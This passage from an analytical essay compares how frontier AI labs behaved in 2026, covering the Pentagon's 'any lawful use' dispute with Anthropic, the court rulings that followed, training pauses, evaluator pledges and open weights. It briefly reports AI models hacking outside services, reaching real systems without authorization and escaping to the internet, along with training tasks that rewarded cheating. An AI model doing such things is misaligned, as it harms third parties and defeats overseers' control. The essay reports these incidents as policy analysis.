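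An earlier influence fits the dates more easily. An unnamed investor told Hays that attitudes began to shift around late 2022, when the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published an essay called "American Dynamism". The essay described defence technology as work in the national interest, and the investor said executives started to think that working with the military was good. This is one person's memory, but the essay did come before all four labs' rule changes.

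DiMaggio and Powell's theory explains why organizations adopt similar structures. The frontier labs kept different legal forms while some of their conduct became more alike, so the theory fits their safety frameworks better than their product launches. Unlike the competition explanation, it also predicts that labs will copy a prominent example even when they would lose little by not doing so.

### When the mission permits the action

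The explanations so far assume that something pushed the labs, but a lab may instead have done what its leaders already thought the mission called for. Anthropic's defence work is the clearest candidate for such *mission-compatible conduct*.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argues that powerful AI could let an autocracy watch and repress its own people far more thoroughly than human officials can. If only one country's military had such AI, other countries could hardly defend themselves. Countermeasures would need AI of comparable power, and a lead might grow because each generation of AI can help build the next. He concludes that democracies must be able to match and outclass autocracies militarily, and gives this as the reason Anthropic supplies AI to defence and intelligence agencies.

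He sets limits based on the same argument, because democratic governments could turn these tools on their own citizens. He would use AI for national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He considers mass domestic surveillance and mass propaganda entirely illegitimate. He finds fully autonomous weapons harder to judge because they have real defensive uses, and he asks for great caution and strong oversight.

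If a director accepts this argument, a contract to analyse foreign intelligence may serve Anthropic's purpose, so it does not show that anything overrode that purpose. A leader can invent such a justification after signing the contract, so it matters when the argument first appeared. Anthropic was already citing service to elected governments when it announced its exceptions in June 2024. Zvi Mowshowitz, who is often critical of the company, also found the essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements and work in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. This evidence makes a late invention less likely, but it doesn't show whether Amodei would have reached the same view if defence work had been bad for business.

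OpenAI also said that the national security work it wanted in January 2024 fitted its mission. Its case is weaker because it gave that explanation only after a journalist noticed the missing ban. Altman's old remark about what he would never do for the Pentagon does not clearly weaken the case further, because he did not specify which things he meant and OpenAI may still be refusing to do them.

Critics can reply that a broad mission can justify anything. "Humanity's long-term benefit" could support selling to the military or refusing to, and releasing a model early or holding it back. The people who interpret the phrase also run the company and own shares in it. If every profitable action turns out to serve the mission, the mission has no effect, and *mission-compatible* conduct is just ordinary business. Futurism made a related criticism of Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, which it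 thought tied a company known for ethical AI to a questionable partner, since Palantir also had a $480 million Army contract for a system that identifies targets.

This is a good objection to relying on mission statements, but it's less convincing as a claim about Anthropic, because its leaders read the mission as ruling out some paying customers and uses. Some people have even criticized the company for these exclusions. Wiblin (2026), in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, defends it against those who attacked it for refusing the Pentagon's terms.

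The critics' point leads to a test with three conditions. A mission constrains a company only if it forbids something profitable, the company made the prohibition known before the offer arrived, and someone other than the executive who wants the deal can enforce it. Anthropic has a reasonable claim to meet the first condition. It partly meets the second, since its 2024 exceptions kept the bans on weapons and censorship. The third is much more doubtful, because the limits in Amodei's essay are his own reading of the company's purpose, not rules in its charter.

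One of the limits may also be temporary. In his February 2026 statement, Amodei refused to supply fully autonomous weapons mainly because current models are too unreliable and proper guardrails do not yet exist. He added that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. A more reliable model could therefore remove part of the objection without any change in the mission.

Amodei himself doubts that ordinary corporate governance, designed to protect shareholders and prevent fraud, can govern AI companies. He suggests that these companies publicly commit not to take certain actions, perhaps in their governing documents. A specific prohibition in those documents would answer the critics better than an essay, because a later chief executive could not get around it simply by reinterpreting the mission.

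### What each explanation predicts

The table below treats each explanation separately, although real decisions may mix them. DiMaggio and Powell would call pressure from one buyer or regulator on all the labs coercive isomorphism, but the table puts it under *common cause*, so the imitation row covers only copying and professional norms.

A lab is outside a market if it does not compete for business there. DeepSeek competes in reasoning models but not for Pentagon contracts, and a research institute that sells nothing would be outside both markets. Labs outside a market are useful for comparison because competition for those customers cannot explain what they do, although they may still compete for staff or prestige.

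Some columns will not distinguish between every pair of explanations. For example, if a mission-based lab acts before its rivals, that is evidence against *competitive override*, but either a common cause or a compatible mission could explain why it went first.

| Explanation | Order | Response to rivals | Stated reasons | Terms | Labs outside the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive override | Less restrained labs first, restrained labs after them | A lab holds back, loses ground, then follows; it may restore the restraint if rivals do | Rivals, more plainly in private than in public | Move towards those of the rival that is taking business | Do not act |
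| Common cause | Any order, but all after the outside change | None, once one allows for the shared cause | The outside change, such as a new law, buyer or threat | Alike where one buyer or law sets them; otherwise free to differ | Act if the cause reaches them |
| Imitation | A prominent lab first, then its admirers | Labs follow even when holding back would cost little | Best practice, or what serious companies do | Close copies, sometimes including wording and flaws | Act if they belong to the same profession |
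| Mission-compatible conduct | Whenever the opportunity arises, possibly before any rival | The lab acts even if rivals abstain, and refuses some things they accept | The mission, in words that predate the opportunity | Limits that follow from the mission and cost the lab something | Act if they share the purpose and have the means |

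## Using the 2026 Pentagon dispute as a test

In early 2026 the Pentagon asked four labs, within weeks of each other, to let it use their models on classified networks for any lawful purpose, without limits set by the companies. OpenAI, Google and xAI signed agreements, while Anthropic refused. The dispute is closer to an experiment than the launch dates or the policy changes of 2024, because the buyer, the demand and the timing were nearly the same for all four labs while their governance structures differed.

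The dispute is still an imperfect test. Anthropic's models were already running on classified networks, so it was defending its existing terms while its rivals were negotiating for access. OpenAI announced its deal on the day the Pentagon dropped Anthropic, its existing supplier, when officials may have been more willing to make concessions. Another limitation is that the pressure came from a customer. Rivals mattered mainly because their willingness to sell made the Pentagon's threat to go elsewhere believable.

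### From the demand to the break

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy required officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Defense One (2026) explains that AI would therefore have to meet only the legal standard that governs the military's use of force in general.

Anthropic asked for two exceptions, for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved. In his statement of 26 February, Amodei argued that the law did too little to limit surveillance, because government agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. His main objection to autonomous weapons was that the models were unreliable. He said that Anthropic had offered to help improve them and that the Pentagon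 had not accepted. By his account, Anthropic's contracts had never included either use, so he was asking to keep the existing arrangement.

Two days earlier, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had given Amodei until Friday to allow unrestricted military use or lose the contract, according to AP's *Hegseth Warns Anthropic to Let Military Use the Company's AI* (2026). DW reports that officials also made two larger threats, to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military contracts, or to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to gain wider authority over its products. Amodei gave way to neither, and pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger while the second implied it was essential.

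OpenAI and xAI had reportedly accepted the new terms by then (The Verge, *Anthropic refuses Pentagon's new terms*). *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) gives this some support. It describes a document, signed by OpenAI and the government on 6 February, that records OpenAI's agreement to an expanded contract. The released version of that contract, which OpenAI calls a draft, contains the disputed wording on refusals. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. If OpenAI had accepted the main terms by 6 February, the opening created by Anthropic's exclusion three weeks later cannot explain OpenAI's willingness to sell.

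Anthropic and the Pentagon came fairly close to a deal. A person familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's last offer included some of Anthropic's own language (*OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's*, 2026), but Anthropic thought officials could still set the limits aside when they saw fit. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* cites New York Times reporting that the final disagreement was over bulk commercial data on Americans, such as location and browsing records. Anthropic would have let the National Security Agency (NSA) use Claude on classified material collected under the foreign surveillance law, but it wanted a binding promise that nobody would use Claude on the commercial data. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, largely confirmed this when he complained on X that Anthropic wanted to keep the department from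 using public databases.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk the same day. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis for Congress, that he also said no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Nguyen (2026), in *Defense secretary Pete Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reproduces a post in which Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic’s models for every LAWFUL purpose".

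### What the labs agreed to

Altman announced OpenAI's agreement hours later. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI said that the first two were the same as Anthropic's and that its own contract protected them better than Anthropic's had.

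OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon permits use "for all lawful purposes". It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Since the Pentagon writes that policy, the clause adds little to the rules the Pentagon already follows. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to law and policy as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. The published excerpts give a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but they contain no general statement that later changes to law or policy would not apply.

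OpenAI's technical protections look stronger than the wording of its contract. Its models run only in the cloud, with safety software that OpenAI controls, and OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside the military. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. Bloomberg notes that a cloud network could still make automated decisions, though it is easier to cut off. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert quoted in Transformer, asked which provision would prevail if the safety software blocked a lawful use, but the contract language needed to answer that question was not public.

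OpenAI and the Pentagon revised the surveillance clause after three days. The original barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but the Defense Intelligence Agency had told Congress in 2021 that it buys phone location data in bulk and believes it needs no warrant. Critics concluded that the clause might allow what Anthropic had feared. After a public backlash, Altman told staff that OpenAI was working with the Pentagon to "make some additions", according to a memo that Notebookcheck describes. The 2 March version bars intentional surveillance of Americans, including through bought personal data, and OpenAI says that the NSA and similar agencies would need a separate agreement. Altman called the original deal "definitely rushed", The Intercept reports.

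The new language addresses the point on which Anthropic's talks failed. If it binds the Pentagon as OpenAI interprets it, the Pentagon gave OpenAI much of what it had refused Anthropic, and the dispute was partly about Anthropic itself. The two labs' terms would then hardly differ, and there would be little for corporate structure to explain. But if "intentionally" and "consistent with applicable laws" leave room for bulk analysis, OpenAI accepted a weaker limit. In March, The Intercept (2026) objected that OpenAI had offered no proof that its limits would hold. The redacted contract pages released in September did not contain that proof.

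Less is known about the other labs. Bloomberg reported an xAI deal for the classified cloud by 28 February. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to classified use of models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies, according to Harris and Cho.

| Lab | Classified-network agreement | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 27 February, amended 2 March | No intentional surveillance, including through bought data | May not direct them where law or policy requires human control |
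| xAI | Reported by 28 February | Terms not public | Terms not public |
| Google | By 1 May | Terms not public | Terms not public |
| Anthropic | None | Sought a binding ban that covered bought data | Sought a ban on fully autonomous weapons |

The claim that Google and xAI accepted looser terms than Anthropic wanted is an inference from the Pentagon's stated policy, as Amodei described it, of contracting only with companies that agree to any lawful use. OpenAI obtained some additions to its terms, so Google may have too.

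### The designation and the courts

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. The Pentagon's formal notice took effect "immediately", an official said in Bloomberg's *Pentagon Notifies Anthropic It’s Deemed Firm a Supply-Chain Risk*. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, and because two laws were involved, it could win one case and lose the other.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the first designation on 26 March, and on 27 August she permanently struck down both the designation and Hegseth's order to other contractors. She found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights and had acted "based on a desire to make a public example" of the company (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

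The other designation came under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one. The law firm Steptoe sets out the reasoning in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority asked only whether the Pentagon's decision was reasonable, and it resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. People might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority thought this concern was sufficient even though Anthropic had no hostile motive, but the dissenting judge thought the law required such a motive.

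This evidence suggests that Anthropic's limits had some effect in practice, which nobody has yet shown for OpenAI's. It also seems to conflict with Amodei's claim in February that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation, unless he distinguishes objecting to an operation from telling a customer that a planned use would break Anthropic's terms.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is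 Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon was replacing Claude. In June it said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models, Fortune (2026) reports, and in September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Even after the ban, US Central Command reportedly used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. This was not one of the two uses Anthropic had refused.

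On 20 November, Michael described a wider disagreement, telling CNBC that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk because its terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Both restrictions go beyond the two exceptions Amodei had defended, but they were in Anthropic's 2024 usage policy, and the company had kept its weapons ban. The two sides may therefore never have agreed on what the dispute covered.

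Other parts of the government kept buying from Anthropic. On 27 October Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, announced a 40% discount on Claude for federal, state and local bodies. Business Today notes that the agreement covers sensitive but unclassified work and leaves the Pentagon's designation in force. Anthropic says about 500 government organizations now use Claude.

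### What the refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic could estimate one loss before it refused. Its 2025 Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year, which was about 0.7% of its $14 billion annualized revenue on 12 February.

The threatened loss was far larger, because Hegseth's order to contractors, taken literally, would have covered Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic's computing. Bloomberg reports that Dean Ball, a former adviser to Trump on AI, called the designation "attempted corporate murder". Anthropic kept its restraint under this threat to its survival, which counts against the *breaking point* version of the claim about competition, though the company may never have believed the threat would stand. By 5 March Amodei was telling customers that the formal letter was much narrower than Hegseth's post and left the vast majority of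 them unaffected.

Anthropic has since described the damage differently in court and to investors. In its legal fight it claimed irreparable harm and billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. No court has adopted that figure. In its prospectus it warned only that it "may experience material revenue losses", as quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Anthropic had reason to stress the harm to a judge and to avoid exaggerating it to people who might buy its shares. Early reports found that some defence contractors had stopped using Claude while others waited to see what happened.

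Anthropic's growth makes any large losses from the dispute harder to see. Annualized revenue passed $47 billion in May, more than three times its February level. Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times, and $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone. Anthropic could still have lost billions compared with what it would have sold without the dispute, which nobody can observe. Some of the growth may have come from the dispute itself, which made Claude better known. Growth slowed to 45% over three months in the third quarter, but Mowshowitz attributes this mainly to a weak run of models and stronger rivals.

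In June the Commerce Department also restricted exports of two Anthropic models, and the company switched them off for all customers until the restrictions ended on 30 June. In its prospectus, Anthropic groups the restrictions with the Pentagon's actions. One would need evidence that the refusal caused the restrictions before counting them as part of the harm Anthropic suffered for refusing.

### Whether company design explains the difference

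Ofer Eldar, a law professor at Berkeley, and Mark Ørberg of Copenhagen Business School make the most developed case that structure matters in the Bloomberg Law article *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). They argue that OpenAI's 2025 conversion changed its nonprofit's purpose. The nonprofit's main job had been to govern the company, and caps on investors' returns reflected the idea that profits belonged in the business. The OpenAI Foundation can now take income from the company and spend it on other causes, beginning with $25 billion for health programmes, disease research and resilience to AI. Eldar and Ørberg compare the foundation to those that control Novo Nordisk and IKEA, which pursue charitable goals while the companies they own compete like any other.

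OpenAI's nonprofit shares in the company's profits, so an OpenAI director can defend a Pentagon contract as income for charity. Anthropic's Trust has no share in the profits, so a director there who wants a controversial contract must argue that the contract itself serves safe AI. On this account, it was harder for Anthropic than for OpenAI to call the Pentagon's terms compatible with its mission.

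One objection is that OpenAI is also a PBC, so its directors have the same kind of duty as Anthropic's, and Eldar and Ørberg concede that courts generally defer to a board's judgment. OpenAI could have refused and Anthropic could have signed, both with little legal risk. The argument therefore depends on how directors reason, and OpenAI's public explanation does not show the reasoning it predicts. OpenAI said that the military needs strong models and that the company wanted to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the labs. It did not mention the Foundation's income, although directors may have discussed it in private.

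Timing is a bigger problem. OpenAI deleted its ban on military use in January 2024, when it still had the older design that Eldar and Ørberg consider more protective. Anthropic's design did not stop the company from signing the same kind of prototype contract as its rivals in 2025. Eldar and Ørberg also rely on the Trust's power to appoint most of the board, but Amodei refused almost seven weeks before Anthropic announced that Trust appointees had become a majority. No public record shows the Trust deciding the matter, and Amodei's statement mentions neither the trustees nor a board vote.

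These objections do not rule out a more modest version of their argument, in which Anthropic's structure may have protected the refusal without producing it. Investors who disliked the decision could not easily replace the directors. A supermajority of investors could change the Trust, and Eldar and Ørberg take the clash as a sign that this power is only for extreme circumstances. But the investors may equally have agreed with Amodei, or thought that a humiliating retreat would do more harm than losing the contract. A founder with a majority of the votes, like Zuckerberg at Meta, could also refuse the Pentagon just as safely.

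The pattern across the labs adds little evidence about whether structure mattered. Four labs faced the demand and one refused. If structure made no difference and each lab was equally likely to be the one that refused, there would still be a 50% chance that the lab refusing had a mission-based body.

### Convictions, commercial position and reputation

The founders' convictions explain the refusal better. In 2024, well before the Pentagon made its demand, Anthropic restricted weapons work and the tracking of people without their consent. Amodei's January 2026 essay sets out nearly the same two limits, but it is weaker evidence than the older policy because he may have written it with the dispute in mind. By 27 February, Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) was already describing "months of negotiations". Anthropic also kept refusing after it was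 punished, which is hard to explain if the limits were only a bargaining position.

Stated convictions are poor evidence until people have to give something up to keep them. Musk has long opposed "new tools for killing people", yet Bloomberg reports that xAI entered a Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. OpenAI's leaders claimed the same two limits as Anthropic's and signed with the Pentagon. Altman and Amodei's public disagreement was over whether existing law, with some technical safeguards, gave enough protection.

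The founders' convictions are hard to separate from Anthropic's structure, because the founders designed that structure and hold positions in it. In October 2026 Dario Amodei was a director and his sister Daniela chaired the board, according to Anthropic. If the board did approve the refusal, it may have been applying the company's public purpose or following its founders, and the result would look the same. A similar demand under a chief executive who did not share those convictions would be a much better test of the structure.

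Commercial position helps explain how Anthropic could afford to refuse. It had raised $30 billion that month, and the contract was a tiny part of its revenue. But Google could have given up the money even more easily, and it signed. Google may have had more to lose by angering Washington, since it sells much else to the government, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI took the deal. Like Anthropic, OpenAI was a young company with little other government business, and it had just raised $110 billion.

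Refusing was also popular. Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States on 28 February, some users uninstalled ChatGPT, and technology workers supported Anthropic. A company known for safety might have foreseen part of this, and backing down would have risked its reputation with staff and customers. But these benefits came after the decision, so they do not show that Anthropic refused to get them. Amodei spent the following week playing down the conflict. He apologized for the tone of a leaked internal post and offered the military Claude at nominal cost during the changeover.

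Reputation had a clearer effect on OpenAI, which went back to the Pentagon within three days of the backlash to ask for tighter language on surveillance. Many of its unhappy users were apparently moving to a rival product. If that is why OpenAI asked for the change, competition made a lab's terms stricter.

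## Looking for parallel restraint and lasting differences

Nearly all the actions compared so far loosened a rule or launched a product. If competition alone decided what labs do, they would not slow down while their rivals kept going. A fair test must therefore include times when a lab held back, and there were several in 2026.

A pause that costs money isn't necessarily evidence against competition. An airline that grounds its planes after a crash loses revenue that week, but it would lose far more from a second crash. Likewise, a lab that cared only about profit would stop some training if its models had just broken into another company. Pauses are more informative when they go beyond what a lab needs to protect its business and happen while rivals carry on.

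### The pauses of 2026

Most of these pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL) or the tasks models practise on during it. The last one affected pretraining, the long first stage of building a model.

| Lab | When | What it held back | What prompted it | What resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April, about a month | Changes to its RL practice tasks; most new product features | Faulty tasks that rewarded cheating; growing security risks | Tasks returned once fixed; most staff went back by early summer |
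| OpenAI | Two weeks, announced 18 August | RL training of its latest models meant for release | The Hugging Face break-in; signs that Astra was dangerous | Smaller runs first, the largest on 28 August |
| Anthropic | Several weeks, announced 31 August | Higher-risk RL tasks; outside cyber tests | Claude models' unauthorized access to real systems | Most RL training and the cyber tests, by 31 August |
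| OpenAI | 11 days, to 1 October | Training of its most capable models | A research model's limited access to the internet | RL training and internal use |
| Anthropic | November to January, at least six weeks | Pretraining of its next model | No incident, according to Amodei | Planned for January |

OpenAI's August pause followed the July break-in at Hugging Face, during which its models also hacked four other services, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It said it slowed down because of the break-in and early evidence that Astra might reach OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, and did not mention what rivals were doing. On 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

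OpenAI's second pause began after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that teams of OpenAI's own agents then attacked its defences, and that the company fixed the flaws they found before restarting. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company on the length of the pause.

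Anthropic's April measures are harder to explain as a response to somebody else, because they came about three months before the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company was producing practice tasks faster than it could check them. It froze changes to the tasks for roughly a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of them. It also suspended most new features and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Suspending features was a commercial sacrifice, though Anthropic did not halt training, and rivals had not yet announced anything similar.

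In August Anthropic was also dealing with accidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It found the first cases only because OpenAI's disclosure had led it to look.

Anthropic's delay of its next model is the best evidence that a lab will slow down alone. OpenAI had been training again since 1 October. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. It also quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial". His reason was that leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models and would extend the training delay if its security work was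 not good enough by January.

It is reasonable to doubt the delay because, as Tech Trenches points out in *Same Song, New Ticker*, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. Anthropic also kept releasing models, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more on 9 November, ten days before its stock-market listing. Still, Tech Trenches believes Anthropic did move something, because the company disclosed the delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

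Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for research on future models is absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of runaway self-improvement from dangerous capability, in which case the waits would add 84 days in total. This is a strong objection about safety, but it has little bearing on whether a lab under competition will slow down at all.

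If Amodei is right about the gaps between labs, none of the pauses was long enough for a lab to lose its place at the frontier. That is roughly what the *breaking point* version of the claim predicts, since under it labs can show restraint while the competitive harm is tolerable. A year-long pause would have been stronger evidence against it.

### From a letter to an accord

Employees asked for a slower pace before their employers did. In July 2026 the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies eventually signed, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI research. It said each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the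 letter. It is good evidence that people inside the labs feel this pressure. But the letter asked for tools to slow the whole frontier, so endorsing it did not commit a lab to slowing down.

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps:

- Each lab gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
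- Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own. Amodei wrote that agreeing on limits would be legally difficult without government support. This is presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

Altman said that OpenAI would adopt the evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports his later view that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, approved of the direction but left the details open, as Rosenbacke and colleagues note. Zuckerberg disagreed. He implied that the industry as a whole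 did not need to slow down and said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

On 29 September all five labs and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to NDTV Profit's list of signatories. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

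By December, the two labs that had promised the most had carried out different amounts of what they promised. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team the promised access. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They may publish their assessments without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data.

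OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the arrangement as fulfilling the White House accord. Mowshowitz thinks it may well do so, but worries that the company has quietly replaced a strong promise with a weaker one.

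The labs moved in the same direction a month apart, but on different terms. This looks like the *manner only* version of the claim, except that the labs were all moving towards more scrutiny. That scrutiny also gives outsiders a partial answer to Tech Trenches, because METR's staff at Anthropic could check whether the company postponed its next model, if their access extends to training plans and they choose to publish what they find.

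### What could have led the labs to hold back

Accidents best explain the August and September pauses. Each pause closely followed an incident, and each lab used it to work on the kind of weakness the incident had exposed. Meta had an accident too. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, mentions Meta's disclosure that a model under development had hacked an outside system. Similar models with similar training failed in similar ways, so the accidents are a *common cause*, though not a wholly external one, since the labs built the models. Accidents explain Anthropic's April freeze less well, and Amodei denies that any incident caused the November delay.

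Fear of regulation probably played some part. American lawmakers were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August, and OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about its plans to delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A lab that wants to head off a law has reason to be seen behaving well. But by the autumn both labs were asking for binding rules. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier RL run continues. Still, a company may prefer a law it helped to write, and critics of Amodei's proposals argue that rules only rich labs can afford to follow would protect those labs from newcomers.

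A company about to list its shares has a motive to keep training, because investors want growth, but it also has a motive to avoid a scandal in the weeks before the sale. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's prospectus listed the delay among the risks to investors. Five weeks later, after the shares had been sold, Amodei presented the same delay as an example to the industry, though both descriptions can be accurate.

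Anthropic's shares rose on the day of his announcement, which is some evidence that investors will tolerate restraint. But the evidence is weaker because MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding the company to its global indexes that same day, so funds that track them had to buy the shares.

If the rivals had agreed to pause, we would expect their pauses to have matching dates and terms, and they had neither. OpenAI's two pauses ended while Anthropic was still planning its longest one. The labs did act alike on evaluators. Altman matched Amodei's pledge on the same day, and all five labs then made a common promise in the accord. They agreed to let outsiders inspect their work, but did not agree to limit the pace of development.

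Altman's quick reply may also have been an example of Amodei's "Race to the Top", in which competition pushes labs toward restraint, contrary to the usual claim. Amodei says that when recruits join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He is not a neutral source on his own strategy. But if he is right even occasionally, competition alone does not predict looser conduct. Its effect depends on what the labs are competing for, since competition for safety-minded researchers will reward different things from competition for Pentagon contracts.

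Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did, which seems right except for short delays. Anthropic reported in the filing that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect it from theft, if Tech Trenches quotes it correctly, and it did so alone. But it has made no open-ended commitment since it dropped its pledge to pause, and it wants Congress to impose 60-to-90-day waits that it has not adopted itself. Anthropic also distinguishes between putting safety first in its own decisions, which it says it already does, and pacing the whole field, which needs other labs and governments. A reader of the prospectus could fairly conclude that only the second counts as pacing.

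There is little evidence that governance structures influenced these decisions. In its accounts of the August pause, OpenAI credits neither the Foundation nor its Safety and Security Committee with the decision. Anthropic says that its security team directed the April effort, and does not mention the Trust. These bodies may have pressed for a pause in private, and directors who answer to a mission may have made it easier for managers to propose one. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs with the best-documented pauses, both have a mission-based body, but they may simply have published more about what they did. Meta, which Zuckerberg controls and which has no such body, says it delayed a model for similar reasons.

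Former OpenAI director Helen Toner, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), thought the pause was a good sign. She said that pacing means taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because a lab has to. An analyst would most like to distinguish voluntary pacing from forced pacing, but mostly cannot do so for the 2026 pauses. The November delay comes closest to a free choice.

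### Advertising and open weights

Labs that respond to the same rivals may keep behaving differently. Two of the clearest differences are in whether they put advertising in their chatbots and whether they release models with open weights. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model without the lab's permission.

| Lab | Main source of income | Advertising, early 2026 | Weights released by the end of 2025 |
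|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Subscriptions, sales to developers | Testing it in ChatGPT | GPT-2 in 2019; two gpt-oss models in August 2025 |
| Anthropic | Businesses and developers | Promised none in Claude | No Claude model |
| Google | Advertising | In AI search summaries, not in the Gemini app | Gemma models, from February 2024 |
| Meta | Advertising | Used chats with its assistant to choose advertisements | Llama models, from 2023 |
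| xAI | Subscriptions, advertising on X | Musk had announced plans for Grok | Grok-1 in March 2024; Grok 2.5 in August 2025 |

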